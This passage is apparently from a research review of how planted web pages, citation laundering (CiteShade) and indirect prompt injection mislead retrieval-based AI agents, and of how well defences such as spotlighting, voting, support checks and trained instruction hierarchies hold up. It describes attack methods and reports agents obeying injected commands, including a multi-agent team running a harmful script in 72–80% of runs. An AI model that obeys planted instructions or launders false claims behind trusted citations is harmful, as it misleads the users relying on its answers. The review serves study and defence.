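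Longer research doesn't solve the problem. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) gave deep-research agents a single misleading document and counted the final reports that adopted its false conclusion. Across seven systems, the average share of such reports rose from 0% without the document to 54.7% with it. The models that checked these documents beforehand had consistently classified them as misleading, so the ability to recognize a misleading document when asked evidently doesn't guarantee that a model will reject its conclusion when writing a report.

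True pages can also mislead an agent. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Lazy Grounding*, changed a detail in benchmark questions so that the answer changed, then planted true documents that answered the altered questions. In the heater example, such a document would be an accurate report that Tarnwick recalled an older model, the T3. Across 12 combinations of model and benchmark, accuracy fell by 5.9 percentage points on average and by 17.3 at most. These drops are much smaller than those from false pages, but fact-checking would not catch any of the planted documents. The effect was greater when the misleading evidence came later or looked more like an answer.

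*SafeSearch* (2025) compared agents' responses with and without search and found that ordinary unreliable pages could move an agent towards unsafe advice, even when no attacker had planted them. Such pages turned up fairly often in the search results. The paper's worked example used Qwen3-8B, a small model.

### Which sources models find credible

A sensible reader would give an anonymous comment less weight than a regulator's notice. An experimenter could test whether a model does the same by changing only the apparent source of a text. The authorship-label experiments that Guo cites, mentioned in the previous section, come closest to this test.

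The other evidence is mostly about wording. Zhang and colleagues cite a finding by Aggarwal and others that authoritative language, quotations, statistics and citations within a page affect whether it appears in generated answers. The planted passages in the Cornell experiments used some of these techniques. The heater's detractor could easily do the same by inventing a case number and a quotation from a fire officer.

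In one Cornell test, on questions about cancelling a broadband contract, the researchers varied the length of the planted text but kept it on the same page. Co-STORM cited that page every time it received the text. But it named the invented cancellation service in only 15% of those runs when the text had about 8 words, 72% at 13 words and 100% at 21. The source was the same anonymous thread each time, so the difference came from how much information the text contained. The test covered one topic and one weak model, and OmniThink showed no clear pattern.

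*Is Deep Research Reliable?* grouped institutions by authority when it generated its misleading documents, so they resemble forged reports more than forum comments. Its 54.7% figure is therefore not an estimate of what an anonymous post could achieve.

### Filtering and voting

The simplest defence is to refuse user-written sources. Zhang and colleagues stopped the attack on Co-STORM by blocking eight large platforms. They warn in their abstract that this makes reports worse, but the average quality score fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5, and a measure of source variety fell from 0.604 to 0.585. They argue that these scores miss the value of first-hand experience, which is plausible but untested. A more obvious problem is that a fixed blocklist would miss a small heater forum.

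Filters that look for strange text also fail. Perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a passage is to a language model, can expose triggers that read like gibberish. But the planted forum comments had lower perplexity than genuine ones, so a filter for high perplexity would have removed genuine comments and kept the planted ones. Zou and colleagues had similar trouble separating their texts from clean ones. They also tried Self-RAG and CRAG, two retrieval schemes that check retrieved passages, and the attack still worked on 73 to 87% of questions. A planted passage on the right subject easily passes a relevance check.

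Zhang and colleagues also considered having a model screen each retrieved snippet. They calculated that this would add 7 to 11% to the number of model calls if only user-written pages were screened, and 33 to 61% if all pages were, but they didn't test how many planted texts it would catch. Their experiments therefore don't fully support their statement that none of their defences works without harming quality. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* tested defences before and after the research stage, which reduced the adoption of false conclusions but didn't eliminate it.

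Comparing sources is more promising because it doesn't require the false page to look odd. Suppose a system answers the question from each source separately and then takes the most common answer. Reading the sources separately stops a planted page from telling the model to ignore the others. If c sources give the correct answer and p planted sources agree on a false one, the correct answer wins when

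c > p

so the system tolerates up to c − 1 planted sources. This is arithmetic, and it assumes that the model reads each page correctly, but it explains when voting could help. In PoisonedRAG's main test, nearly all five passages were planted and no vote could have saved the answer. With one planted text in five, at least two of the other four would have to answer the question correctly.

Retrieving more passages is a weaker version of the same idea. Zou and colleagues retrieved 50 passages instead of five, so that planted ones made up only about a tenth, and their attack still succeeded on 41% of HotpotQA questions. A vote would have needed six correct answers from the 45 or so genuine passages to outvote the planted ones. However, voting works poorly on HotpotQA because its questions often require facts from two documents, and neither document alone gives the answer. The same is true of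 the questions in *Synthetic Web*. A system would have to vote on the individual facts and then combine them.

A system could require t independent sources before it recommends anything, so that t − 1 planted sources would not be enough. A threshold of two would have kept out Sol Azteca when one page was altered, but the attack on three pages could still have succeeded. Counting sites instead of pages would help against someone who posts on many pages of one forum, but not against someone with accounts on three forums.

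The heater case is difficult for any scheme of this kind. If nobody has published a denial, c is zero and one thread is enough to win a vote. A threshold of two would block the rumour, but it would also block a genuine recall that only the regulator had announced so far, unless the system accepted the regulator's notice without a second source.

### Cited grounding and raw text

The main experiments here do not establish whether cited grounding is safer than raw passthrough. Zou and colleagues gave raw passages to a model that wrote short answers without citations. Shah and Ozgur let agents read whole articles and scored their accuracy. Zhang and colleagues attacked systems that write cited reports, but did not test a version that received the same pages raw. The models, questions and attacks all differ, so comparing GPT-5's 18.2% accuracy with Co-STORM's 30.7% mention rate would not show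 which approach is safer. A proper comparison would send the same planted page to the same main model, once directly and once through a grounding model, and count how often the final answer states the false claim as fact.

The Cornell agents show that requiring citations doesn't filter out planted text. Co-STORM adds material to its shared notes only after an agent has cited it, yet in both the snippet test and the full-thread test, the planted text got into those notes every time it reached Co-STORM. OmniThink, which passes its selected passages straight to the model that writes the report, named the inventions least often. The researchers attribute this to OmniThink selecting passages by their similarity to each section of the report, so the result isn't evidence that raw text is safer in general.

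Chang and colleagues studied injected orders rather than false claims, but their result bears on hand-offs between agents. When a single GPT-4o agent read a poisoned email telling it to run a harmful script, it complied in 2 to 4% of runs. In a team of GPT-4o agents, the script ran in 72 to 80% of runs. They suggest this happened because the agent that runs code received the script from a trusted teammate and never saw the email. They also changed the wording of the attack and the agent software for the team test, so the hand-off may not account for the whole rise.

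## Experiments in which the citation names the wrong source

In the Cornell experiments, one agent praised an invented restaurant and cited the websites of two real restaurants as the source. A similar mistake would help the heater's detractor, because an answer that reports the T4 recall is far more persuasive when it cites the regulator's list than when it cites an anonymous thread. Models cite the wrong source even when nobody is attacking them, and an attacker can exploit this.

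### Citations added after the fact

Some systems write the answer first and then look for pages to cite, so their citations cannot show where the answer came from. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) asked whether citations are better when the model reads the documents first and writes the citations itself. They looked for post-rationalisation, their term for when a model produces an answer it learned in training and then cites a document that seems to match. In their example, a model that has learned the capital of Germany cites a page about Berlin's nightlife because the word "Berlin" appears on it.

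Researchers tested Command R+, a large Cohere model trained to write cited answers, on real search questions with five Wikipedia passages each. They took a short phrase that the model had given a citation for, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of a different passage and asked the question again. A bare phrase supports nothing, so the model had no good reason to cite the altered passage for it. When the phrase reappeared in the new answer, the model cited the altered passage for it in 12% of cases if the passage was a random one, 57% if it was on topic but previously uncited, and 55% if the model had cited it before for something else.

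The 57% is the rate at which a decoy phrase attracted a citation in the worst of three tests on one model, Command R+, though the paper's abstract presents it as a share of citations that lack faithfulness. The share of the model's ordinary citations that are unfaithful could be much lower or higher. The test also can't show that the answers came from training, because the model may have taken the answer from the right passage and then cited the decoy as well.

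The gap between 12% and 57% suggests that a passage has to look relevant before a stray phrase can attract a citation. This fits van Dort and Heuss's finding that matching names largely determined whether a small Llama model cited. They also tested the model on 6,808 questions that each needed several documents. It cited exactly the right set in 0.1% of its answers, although formatting errors probably made this figure too low. Strengthening the components they had linked to citing raised the figure to 2.4%. On simpler questions, the same adjustment also slightly increased citations to irrelevant documents, so these components seem to control how readily the model cites more than how well it chooses documents. Van Dort and Heuss warn that someone who knows what triggers a citation could use this to insert unfaithful citations.

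### Authorship labels

A label can also change which document a model cites. Abolghasemi, Azzopardi and colleagues gave three models questions whose answer appeared in only one of the retrieved passages (*Evaluation of Attribution Bias in Generator-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, 2024). They labelled each passage as written by a human or by a language model, and sometimes the label was false. In the best-controlled version of the test, they swapped the labels without changing the passages.

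With human-written passages from Natural Questions, 45.7% of Llama 3's citations named the right passage when that passage was labelled "LLM" and the others "Human". Swapping the labels raised this to 57.4%, and raised GPT-4's figure from 65.8% to 69.1%. Across the three models and two datasets, labelling the right passage as human improved the precision or recall of the citations by 3 to 15 percentage points. The labels mostly affected which passages the models cited. The answers barely changed, and GPT-4's were correct slightly less often after the swap.

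All three models are old, and a model biased toward human authors is not necessarily biased toward competent ones. It might still treat an anonymous poster and a product-safety regulator alike, since both are human.

### CiteShade

Guo turned these weaknesses into an attack called CiteShade. Each question comes with three sources. Two are genuine and contain the evidence for the correct answer, and the attacker writes the third. The attacker chooses a false answer and one of the genuine sources, then tries to make the model give that answer and cite that source for it. In the heater example, the model would take the recall from the forum thread and cite the regulator's list.

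PoisonedRAG set two conditions for a planted text, and CiteShade adds a third, that the model must cite the trusted source. As in PoisonedRAG, an outside language model writes the false text and the attacker tries versions until one works. In CiteShade, the attacker tests them on the target system itself and makes about three attempts per question. The finished text contains no commands. It reads like a short encyclopaedia entry with invented details, and to meet the third condition, the attacker adds a statement at the end that the trusted source, identified by its number in the prompt, confirms the false answer.

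Guo tested six small open-weight models on 100 questions from each of two datasets, MultiModalQA and HotpotQA. The table shows the MultiModalQA results. An answer counts as laundered if it contains the false claim and cites the trusted source. The last column shows results for a cruder attack that directly instructs the model to give the false answer and cite that source.

| Model | Cited trusted source, no attack | False answer, no command | Laundered, no command | Laundered, with command |
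|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 25% | 68% | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 1% | 48% | 0% | 1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 65% | 91% | 30% | 32% |
| Qwen3-8B | 60% | 80% | 9% | 47% |
| Phi-4-mini | 41% | 88% | 27% | 41% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 36% | 85% | 64% | 84% |

Guo used Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the reference model, to select the planted texts. The attack raised the model's rate of false answers from 1% to 68%, but its effect on citations is less clear. The model cited the trusted source in 25 of 100 answers both with and without the attack. Under attack, 13 answers were false and cited the trusted source, compared with about 17 expected if the two were unrelated (0.68 × 0.25). The simplest explanation is that the model often kept citing the source it would have cited anyway, even when its answer was false.

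On Gemma-4-E4B, the attack clearly redirected citations. The share of answers that cited the trusted source rose from 36% to 69%, and 64% of answers were laundered. The 84% in the last column instead reflects the model obeying an injected instruction, which some outputs repeated word for word. A defence against injection might stop that attack, but the version that reached 64% contains no instruction to remove.

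Guo concludes that a model is more vulnerable the more readily it cites. Qwen2-VL-2B fits this pattern because it almost never cites in the standard format and so has few citations to launder. The other five models don't fit it well. Without an attack, Qwen3-8B cited the trusted source in 60% of answers and Gemma in 36%, but under the version with no command, Qwen3-8B laundered only 9% and Gemma 64%.

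On HotpotQA, the version of the attack with no command laundered up to 49% of answers, but some of these models give the false answer even without an attack. Qwen3-8B's HotpotQA answers met the definition of laundering 13% of the time without the attack and 19% with it. Each figure is based on 100 questions, so a difference of a few points means little.

### Position and numbering

The order of the sources affects how often laundering occurs. Without an attack, the reference model cited the first source in 6% of answers, the second in 25% and the third in 20%. Guo moved the trusted source from first to second and put the attacker's source third. Laundering rose from 3% to 13% when the planted text contained a command, and from 2% to 6% when it was a single false sentence. The new order also produced more false answers, so the model's tendency to cite the second source does not explain the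 whole increase.

Citations also followed labels. When Guo swapped the labels so that "S1" marked the attacker's text, the model cited S1 in 20% of answers and the source previously labeled S1 in 10%. The rates in this test are all multiples of 10%, so it probably used very few questions.

Both effects helped the attack, but a real attacker could not count on them. The detractor writes the forum post before anyone asks a question and can't know that the regulator's list will be source number two. Guo forbids the attacker to reorder sources but still uses the favourable order in the main tests, arguing that an attacker can influence the order indirectly through titles, dates or the choice of source to exploit. The detractor could instead write that the regulator confirmed the recall, but Guo didn't test whether a name works as well as a number.

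The tests also fixed the three sources in advance. In a separate check, Guo added the planted texts to a collection of about 500 documents, and a standard retriever put them among the top five results 97% of the time. In a search engine, the planted texts would compete with far more documents.

Prompting the reference model to add a citation to every claim raised laundering under the direct command from 13% to 29%, perhaps because each extra citation was another chance for the attack to succeed. A developer might well add such an instruction to make answers easier to check.

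### Which source caused the answer

The laundering rates so far come from the answers alone. Guo's full definition also requires the attacker's source to have influenced the answer more than any other source did. To measure a source's influence, Δᵢ, Guo uses the deletion test described in the second section, which removes source i and measures how far the probabilities of the possible answers shift. For an answer that cites source b, the causal citation gap is

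CCG = maxᵢ Δᵢ − Δ_b

The gap is zero when the cited source is the most influential one. It grows as another source accounts for more of the answer.

Suppose the shopper's agent reads the forum thread, the regulator's list and Tarnwick's safety page, and can only answer that there was a recall or that there wasn't. With all three sources, it reports a recall with probability 0.90. Without the thread this falls to 0.05, without the list it rises to 0.95, and without Tarnwick's page it is 0.92. (These numbers are invented.) The influence of the thread is then

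Δ(thread) = 0.90 ln(0.90 / 0.05) + 0.10 ln(0.10 / 0.95) ≈ 2.38

The same calculation gives about 0.02 for the list and almost zero for Tarnwick's page. If the agent cites the list, the gap is 2.38 − 0.02 = 2.36, which exposes the laundering. If it cites the thread, the gap is zero.

Guo also defines a targeted version, which measures only the effect on the attacker's answer y*. The paper prints its two terms in the wrong order, so that the result is negative where the accompanying text calls for a positive one. The formula that matches the description is

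Δᵢ(y*) = NLL(y* | Q, S∖{Sᵢ}) − NLL(y* | Q, S)

Q is the question, S is the set of sources, and NLL is the negative log-likelihood, which is higher for less likely answers. For the thread, this gives −ln 0.05 + ln 0.90 ≈ 2.89. The formula as printed would give −2.89.

Guo applied the targeted measure to successful attacks of five kinds, 20 of each. Removing the attacker's source had the largest effect every time, with averages between 3.9 and 4.8. A change of that size makes the false answer roughly 50 to 120 times less likely. Guo concludes from this in the abstract that the malicious source is the cause "in every measured case". But Guo did not run this test on the strongest attack, which produced the 68% and 13% figures. For that attack, Guo compared the sources' influence in the 13 laundered answers. The attacker's source was the most influential in only five of them, so the laundering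 rate falls from 13% to 5% under the full definition. In seven others, the most influential source was the trusted one that the model had cited.

Guo calls those seven citations honest, although the cited pages don't support the claims. The general measure covers the whole output, so a genuine source can score highly because it shaped the surrounding facts or the wording, even if the false answer came from elsewhere. Guo acknowledges this limitation and suggests an estimator restricted to the answer's factual content. A shopper who opens the regulator's list and finds no recall has been misled whichever source scored higher, so 13% is the better estimate of the harm to readers. The 5% figure is more useful for judging whether the attack works as the theory describes.

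### Three defences

Perplexity filters did no better here than against the planted forum comments. Clean text had a perplexity of 10.3. The attack documents written by a language model had 12.2, or 14.7 in the version Guo tested, which added the statement about the trusted source. Cruder one-sentence attacks ranged from 23 to 183, so a filter could remove those.

Checking whether the cited source supports the claim should work much better, because in a laundered answer the source does not contain the claim. Guo had a separate language model judge whether each cited source entailed its claim, and only 2 of the 13 laundered answers from the strongest attack passed. But the checker also rejected 29 of 49 cited answers when there was no attack, a false-positive rate of 0.59, which is high enough to make it of little use.

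Many of these mistakes involved sentences that say only where some information came from, so the checker had no claim to judge. Skipping these sentences would make the system vulnerable again, because the attacker's added statement is partly a sentence of this kind. The checker could instead work out which claim the sentence refers to and check that claim, as the standard definition of support already requires, but Guo did not test this. The paper argues that support checking is bound to fail because the checker never sees the attacker's text, but its own results suggest a more ordinary problem, which is that the checker rejects too much.

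The third defence uses the causal citation gap. The system runs the model four times, once with all three sources and once with each source removed. It flags the answer if the gap is above a threshold, which Guo sets so that about 95% of answers generated without an attack fall at or below it. The system then removes the most influential source and generates a new answer. This can repair the answer as well as reject the citation, and the new answer was correct in about 40% of flagged cases.

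On the reference model, the causal check caught 10 of 13 laundered answers when the attack used a command, and wrongly flagged 6% of the answers with citations. Laundering fell from 13% to 3%. Against the strongest attack, the check caught 6 of 13 laundered answers and wrongly flagged 15% of the answers with citations, and laundering fell only to 7%. A version that tests fewer sources caught 6 of the 13 answers laundered by the command.

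The check works badly on models that cite a lot. Even without an attack, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini often cite a source other than the most influential one, so their normal gaps are large. With a threshold high enough to tolerate those gaps, the check caught no laundering, and with a threshold of zero, it wrongly flagged 28 to 45% of answers. Wallat and colleagues were looking for this same mismatch between citation and influence. Because it occurs without an attack, a large gap is weak evidence of an attack on such a model.

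Guo then let the attacker adapt to the causal check. The adapted text quotes a sentence from the trusted source, which gives that source some influence on the answer and so narrows the gap. False answers fell from 68% to 59%, but laundering rose from 13% to 21%. The check still caught a little over 40% of laundered answers, but the rate of undetected laundering rose from 7% to 12%. The number of laundered answers in which the attacker's source had the most influence stayed at five.

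The causal check, like the support check, correctly accepts an accurate citation to the thread, so a detractor who finds laundering too difficult can settle for having the thread cited.

### Tracing the planted text afterwards

If someone notices the false answer, the operator can look for the text that caused it. *CiteShade* discusses TracLLM, a tool that finds the texts that contributed most to an output by changing the context and watching the result. According to Guo, it takes minutes per output, which is too slow for checking every answer but acceptable in an investigation.

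Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Who Taught the Lie?*, propose a faster method called RAGOrigin. It starts from a question and a wrong answer that a user has reported. It ranks the whole collection by similarity to the question and gives the model the texts in groups of five, most similar first. It stops when half of the groups it has tried did not produce the wrong answer. This usually leaves a few dozen suspect texts.

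Each suspect then gets three scores, for its similarity to the question, how well it helps a second model predict the question, and how well it helps that model predict the wrong answer. RAGOrigin puts the scores on a common scale and averages them:

RS(u) = (ES(u) + SC(u) + GC(u)) / 3

A clustering algorithm splits the suspects into two groups, and the system treats the group with the higher average as planted.

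The paper compares RAGOrigin with several other methods. The table gives the results on Natural Questions for PoisonedRAG and for Phantom, an attack that makes the system refuse to answer. "Wrongly flagged" is the share of clean texts that a method labeled planted, and "missed" is the share of planted texts that it labeled clean.

| Method | PoisonedRAG: wrongly flagged | PoisonedRAG: missed | Phantom: wrongly flagged | Phantom: missed |
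|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Self-RAG | 85% | 0% | 4% | 28% |
| RobustRAG | 40% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| RAGForensics | 5% | 0% | 2% | 79% |
| RAGOrigin | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

RAGForensics uses a language model to identify texts that look poisoned. Zhang and colleagues think it fails on Phantom because instructions in the planted texts mislead that model too. RAGForensics does almost as well as RAGOrigin on plain false claims such as the heater recall. After the operator removed the texts that RAGOrigin identified, none of nine attacks succeeded on more than 1% of questions in any of five datasets. Tracing one answer took about two seconds on a machine with eight GPUs.

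These comparisons come from RAGOrigin's own developers, who adapted most of the rival methods from other purposes. They also planted five texts per question by default, which gives the clustering algorithm a clearer group to find than a single forum post would.

RAGOrigin avoids the deletion test's weakness when an attacker has posted the same lie twice, because it scores each text separately and each copy would still help the second model predict the false answer. It also doesn't use citations, so a laundered citation wouldn't make it identify the wrong page.

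RAGOrigin depends on someone recognising that the answer is wrong and reporting it truthfully. Zhang and colleagues assume honest reports, but a manufacturer has a reason to report a true answer about a recall as an error. RAGOrigin would then look for the text that led to the answer and could find the regulator's notice, and an operator who trusted the result would delete the best source in the collection. The method also requires access to the whole collection and the power to remove texts from it. The operator of an agent that searches the open web has neither and can at most block the thread.

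## Experiments with warnings and markers on untrusted text

A developer can label a forum thread as untrusted before the model reads it, whereas tracing a false answer back to the thread helps only after someone has read the answer. OpenClaw's security notice, described in the first section, is one such label. Researchers have tested several others, mostly by counting how often the model obeys instructions hidden in the labelled text. These tests provide much less evidence about whether the model believes false statements in that text.

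### Spotlighting

In *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, Hines, Lopez and colleagues at Microsoft (2024) began with a plain warning prefix. In the system prompt, they asked the model to summarise a document and told it not to take any instructions from the document. They then tested three methods, which they call spotlighting, that keep this warning but also change how the document appears in the prompt.

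- Delimiting puts a marker before the document and another after it.
- Datamarking repeats a marker throughout the document, for example by replacing every space with a caret. The forum post would begin "Tarnwick^recalled^the^T4".
- Encoding converts the whole document to base64, a standard code made of letters, digits and a few symbols, which the model has to decode as it reads.

The system prompt explains the marking in each case. With delimiters, an injected sentence in the middle of a long page may be thousands of tokens away from the nearest marker. Datamarking puts a marker beside every word, and encoding makes the whole document look different from the developer's text.

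Hines and colleagues tested these methods on 1,000 documents, each with a planted instruction to drop the task and reply with a single keyword. They counted an attack as successful only if the keyword replaced the whole answer. If the model summarised the document and mentioned that it contained an odd instruction, the attack had failed. These are the approximate results for GPT-3.5-Turbo when it summarised documents:

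| Method | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| No defence | 50 to 60% |
| Warning only | almost unchanged |
| Warning and delimiters | about half the original rate |
| Warning and datamarking | 3.1% |
| Warning and encoding | 0.0% |

The warning alone worked better with an older model, text-davinci-003, but many attacks still succeeded. When the task was answering questions about a document, attacks succeeded 8% of the time on GPT-3.5-Turbo and 1% of the time on GPT-4 with datamarking.

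These figures are now mainly of historical interest because the models are several generations old and every attack was a variation on the same simple instruction. GPT-3.5-Turbo also did much worse on ordinary language tasks when the text was encoded, so some of the protection behind the 0.0% for encoding may have come from the model failing to read the document properly. GPT-4 handled encoded text well on most tasks, and Hines and colleagues recommend encoding only for models that strong.

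They also looked for ways around their own methods. An attacker who knows the delimiter can write it into the page, so that the text after it seems to come from the developer. For this reason they advise against using delimiters in practice. An attack written without spaces would escape a datamarking scheme that only replaces spaces, so they suggest inserting the markers at random positions and choosing a new marker for every request. If the marker has k characters from a set of N, an attacker guesses it with probability

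1 / Nᵏ

which for five characters from a set of 30 is about one in 24 million. A random marker makes it hard to forge the boundary of the untrusted text. It doesn't help if the model sees an instruction that is clearly marked as untrusted and follows it anyway.

Hines and colleagues say they don't clearly understand why spotlighting works, but they suggest that it makes the origin of the text more obvious to the model. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a version that inserted a control token after every eight characters of an email's sender, subject and body. Tests that varied the method's settings suggested that it instead worked mainly by breaking up the tokens of the attack text. If so, the model may learn little from the markers about who wrote the email. The paper predicts that the method will work less well against attacks in some languages.

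### Training models to rank instructions

A developer can also train the model to treat instructions differently depending on where they come from. In 2024, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed an instruction hierarchy in which the developer's instructions outrank the user's, and both outrank anything in a web page or tool result. The model trains on examples where these levels conflict and learns to follow the higher one.

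StruQ, by Chen, Piet and colleagues, puts the request and the outside data in separate fields with reserved markers between them. Ordinary code removes those markers from the data, so a web page can't forge them. The model then trains on examples where the data contains a planted instruction and the correct answer ignores it. SecAlign, a later method from an overlapping group, trains on pairs of answers, making the one that follows the original request more likely than the one that follows the planted instruction. Meta SecAlign is a version of the open model Llama 3.3 70B trained this way.

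Training has an advantage over a warning prefix because it gives the model many examples of the rule being applied. But the model still processes everything as one sequence of tokens, so training doesn't guarantee that it will apply the rule to attacks unlike those in the examples.

### Attackers who know the defence

A test with a fixed list of attacks shows only that a defence stops those attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences with attacks that could adapt to them. Most of the defences were against prompt injection, but some were against jailbreaks, where the user is the attacker.

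Their main attack on agents was an automated search. A language model wrote eight candidate texts at a time, and the researchers' program planted them where the defended agent would read them. A second model scored each attempt from 1 to 10 for how close it came to the attacker's goal. Each new round built on a mix of the best and most varied attempts, up to a limit of 800 queries. They tested the attack on 80 office tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent reads messages, calendars and travel information that may contain planted instructions.

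The table shows the success rate of AgentDojo's standard fixed attack, then the success rate of the search. The last column is for prompt sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so that the model does not lose track of the request.

| Model | No added defence | Spotlighting | Prompt sandwiching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% → 100% | 28% → 99% | 21% → 95% |
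| GPT-5 Mini | 0% → 75% | 0% → 47% | 0% → 69% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35% → 100% | 28% → 99% | 25% → 100% |
| Meta SecAlign 70B | 5% → 96% | 1% → 99% | 4% → 99% |

The fixed attack succeeded in 35% of cases against the ordinary Llama model and 5% against Meta SecAlign, which was trained to resist such attacks. The search still succeeded against Meta SecAlign in 96% of cases, though it needed a median of 37 queries to find its first success, compared with 14 against ordinary Llama.

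Spotlighting did little even against the fixed attack. The static attack success rates "as low as 1%" that Nasr and colleagues mention for the prompting defences come from spotlighting on Meta SecAlign, which alone had reduced the rate to 5%. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, spotlighting lowered the rate by two percentage points.

The exception is GPT-5 Mini, where spotlighting lowered the search's success rate from 75% to 47%. This doesn't fit the paper's conclusion that prompting defences offer no improvement. Nasr and colleagues believe a larger search budget would also achieve a high success rate on this model, but they didn't test this.

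They describe the spotlighting they tested as special delimiter tokens around part of the text, which sounds like the variant that Hines and colleagues had advised against. If so, the table provides little evidence about random datamarking or encoding. Datamarking would stop an attacker from forging a boundary, but many of the successful attacks didn't involve forging one. A common technique was to present the malicious action as a step the agent had to complete before doing what the user wanted. An agent can still find that argument persuasive when a marker shows where the text came from.

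To attack StruQ, Nasr and colleagues trained a model by reinforcement learning. They gave it the StruQ paper's explanation of its method and let it revise each attack over five rounds, in 32 separate sessions per example. The model succeeded in every case they tested, usually by writing text that looked like a system prompt. StruQ removes its reserved markers from the data, but it can't remove ordinary sentences written in a developer's tone.

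They also ran a public contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Contestants found 265 successful attacks against spotlighting and 178 against prompt sandwiching. On four of the six models in the spotlighting challenge, a larger share of submissions succeeded with spotlighting than without it. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the share rose from 28.8% to 43.7%. This is weak evidence that spotlighting backfires, because the challenge used a single task and contestants of mixed ability chose what to submit and how often. At least one contestant eventually beat each of the 29 combinations of model and defence, while the automated search beat 69% of them.

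These attackers could watch how the agent responded and try again. The heater's detractor can't watch the shopper's agent, but if that agent is a public product, the detractor can buy the same one and test attacks on it. A patient amateur could find an attack that takes 14 attempts.

Automated attackers have improved since then. OpenAI trained one called GPT-Red and compared it with human attackers on a copy of an earlier public contest, with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and the humans in 13%, whereas Nasr and colleagues had found that humans outperformed automated attackers. The test confirms the general point about persistent attackers, but it did not isolate the effect of any warning or marker, so it does not replicate the spotlighting experiment.

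### Success rates in 2026

The system cards that AI companies publish with new models now give success rates for indirect injection. A rate means little without the number of attempts behind it. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At p = 1%, that is 14% after 15 attempts and 63% after 100. Real attempts aren't independent, because a model may resist one scenario every time and fail another easily. VentureBeat reports an example from the card for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026. When that model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. If attempts were independent, at least one success in 200 would be almost certain, but the measured rate was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. In a restricted coding environment, the same kind of attack failed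 all 200 times.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports two main results for indirect injection. OpenAI ran the first test itself, with GPT-Red as the attacker. Gray Swan, which tests AI systems for security weaknesses, ran the second with 1,810 attacks selected from its public contests. Anthropic's July card for Claude Opus 5 also includes a Gray Swan test, and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives the figures.

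| Model | Attacks from | Attempts | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's GPT-Red | average per attempt | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's GPT-Red | average per attempt | 0.21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan | up to 15 | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan | up to 15 | 8.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan | up to 15 | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan | up to 15 | 2.0% |

From Sol to Astra, the attack success rate fell about 18-fold on OpenAI's own test but only about threefold on Gray Swan's. The comparison is rough because the two tests count success differently. Still, one would expect this gap if training helps most against attacks like those used in training, since OpenAI trained Astra against an automated attacker similar to GPT-Red. Nasr and colleagues had argued that training against a fixed set of attacks fails, and that for image classifiers, only training against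 attacks optimised during training had worked. OpenAI's method is much closer to training against optimised attacks, and Astra's results suggest that it helps.

The attacks in Gray Swan's benchmark came from contests that ended by April, months before Astra's release, so the attackers could not adapt them to Astra. A determined attacker with access to Astra might do better than 8.5%. The Claude and GPT figures may also reflect different sets of attacks and different safeguards, so they should not be used to rank the two companies' models.

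For browser agents, The Decoder reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 test scenarios. Anthropic ran this test in its own software, whose safeguards can greatly affect the result. According to VentureBeat's account of the card for Opus 4.8, attacks on the browser agent succeeded in 31.5% of attempts without safeguards and 0.5% with them. The difference was smaller for the earlier Opus 4.5. In Anthropic's tests of its Chrome extension, where an adaptive attacker had 100 attempts in each environment, the attack success rate was 8.0% without safeguards and 1.4% with improved safeguards.

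These figures combine the effects of the model's training with those of any safeguards around it, so they don't measure how much a warning prefix or a marker contributed. A developer who puts a warning in front of web pages and uses an ordinary open model shouldn't expect similar results.

### Opinions on whether injection can be fully prevented

David C, writing for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, doubted that there would be a complete fix for prompt injection. According to The Decoder, OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports a 1% success rate for an adaptive attacker against Anthropic's browser agent. It describes that rate as a meaningful risk and says the problem remains unsolved. It adds that Microsoft uses spotlighting as one of several layers of defence.

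Some developers have since become more optimistic. Willison (2026) quotes Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code at Anthropic, calling Opus 5 "very hard to prompt inject successfully". The pessimists could still be right, since an attack can be very hard without being impossible. In practice, the two sides disagree about how much an agent should be allowed to do when a few attacks still work. An agent that only answers questions about heaters can tolerate an attack success rate that would be too high for one that can also send payments. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* notes that these rates come from test environments and are not the probability of a real breach.

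### Obeying a page and believing it

The false recall contains no instruction, so an agent that repeated it would not have failed the experiments above. Hines and colleagues, for example, would have counted "Tarnwick recalled the T4 after two fires" as a correct summary of the forum post. StruQ and SecAlign likewise train models to ignore planted instructions but still use the data to do the task, and a model can improve at this without getting any better at rejecting false claims.

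Hines and colleagues tested datamarking on SQuAD, a benchmark in which the model answers questions from a given passage, and found no loss of accuracy. This is one of the strongest arguments for datamarking, but it also shows a limitation, since the model apparently took facts from marked passages as readily as from unmarked ones. That is useful when a passage is true, but there is no reason to expect the markers to make the model more careful when it is false. SQuAD's passages are genuine, though, and its questions are about what the passages say, so the result doesn't directly measure whether the model believes what it reads.

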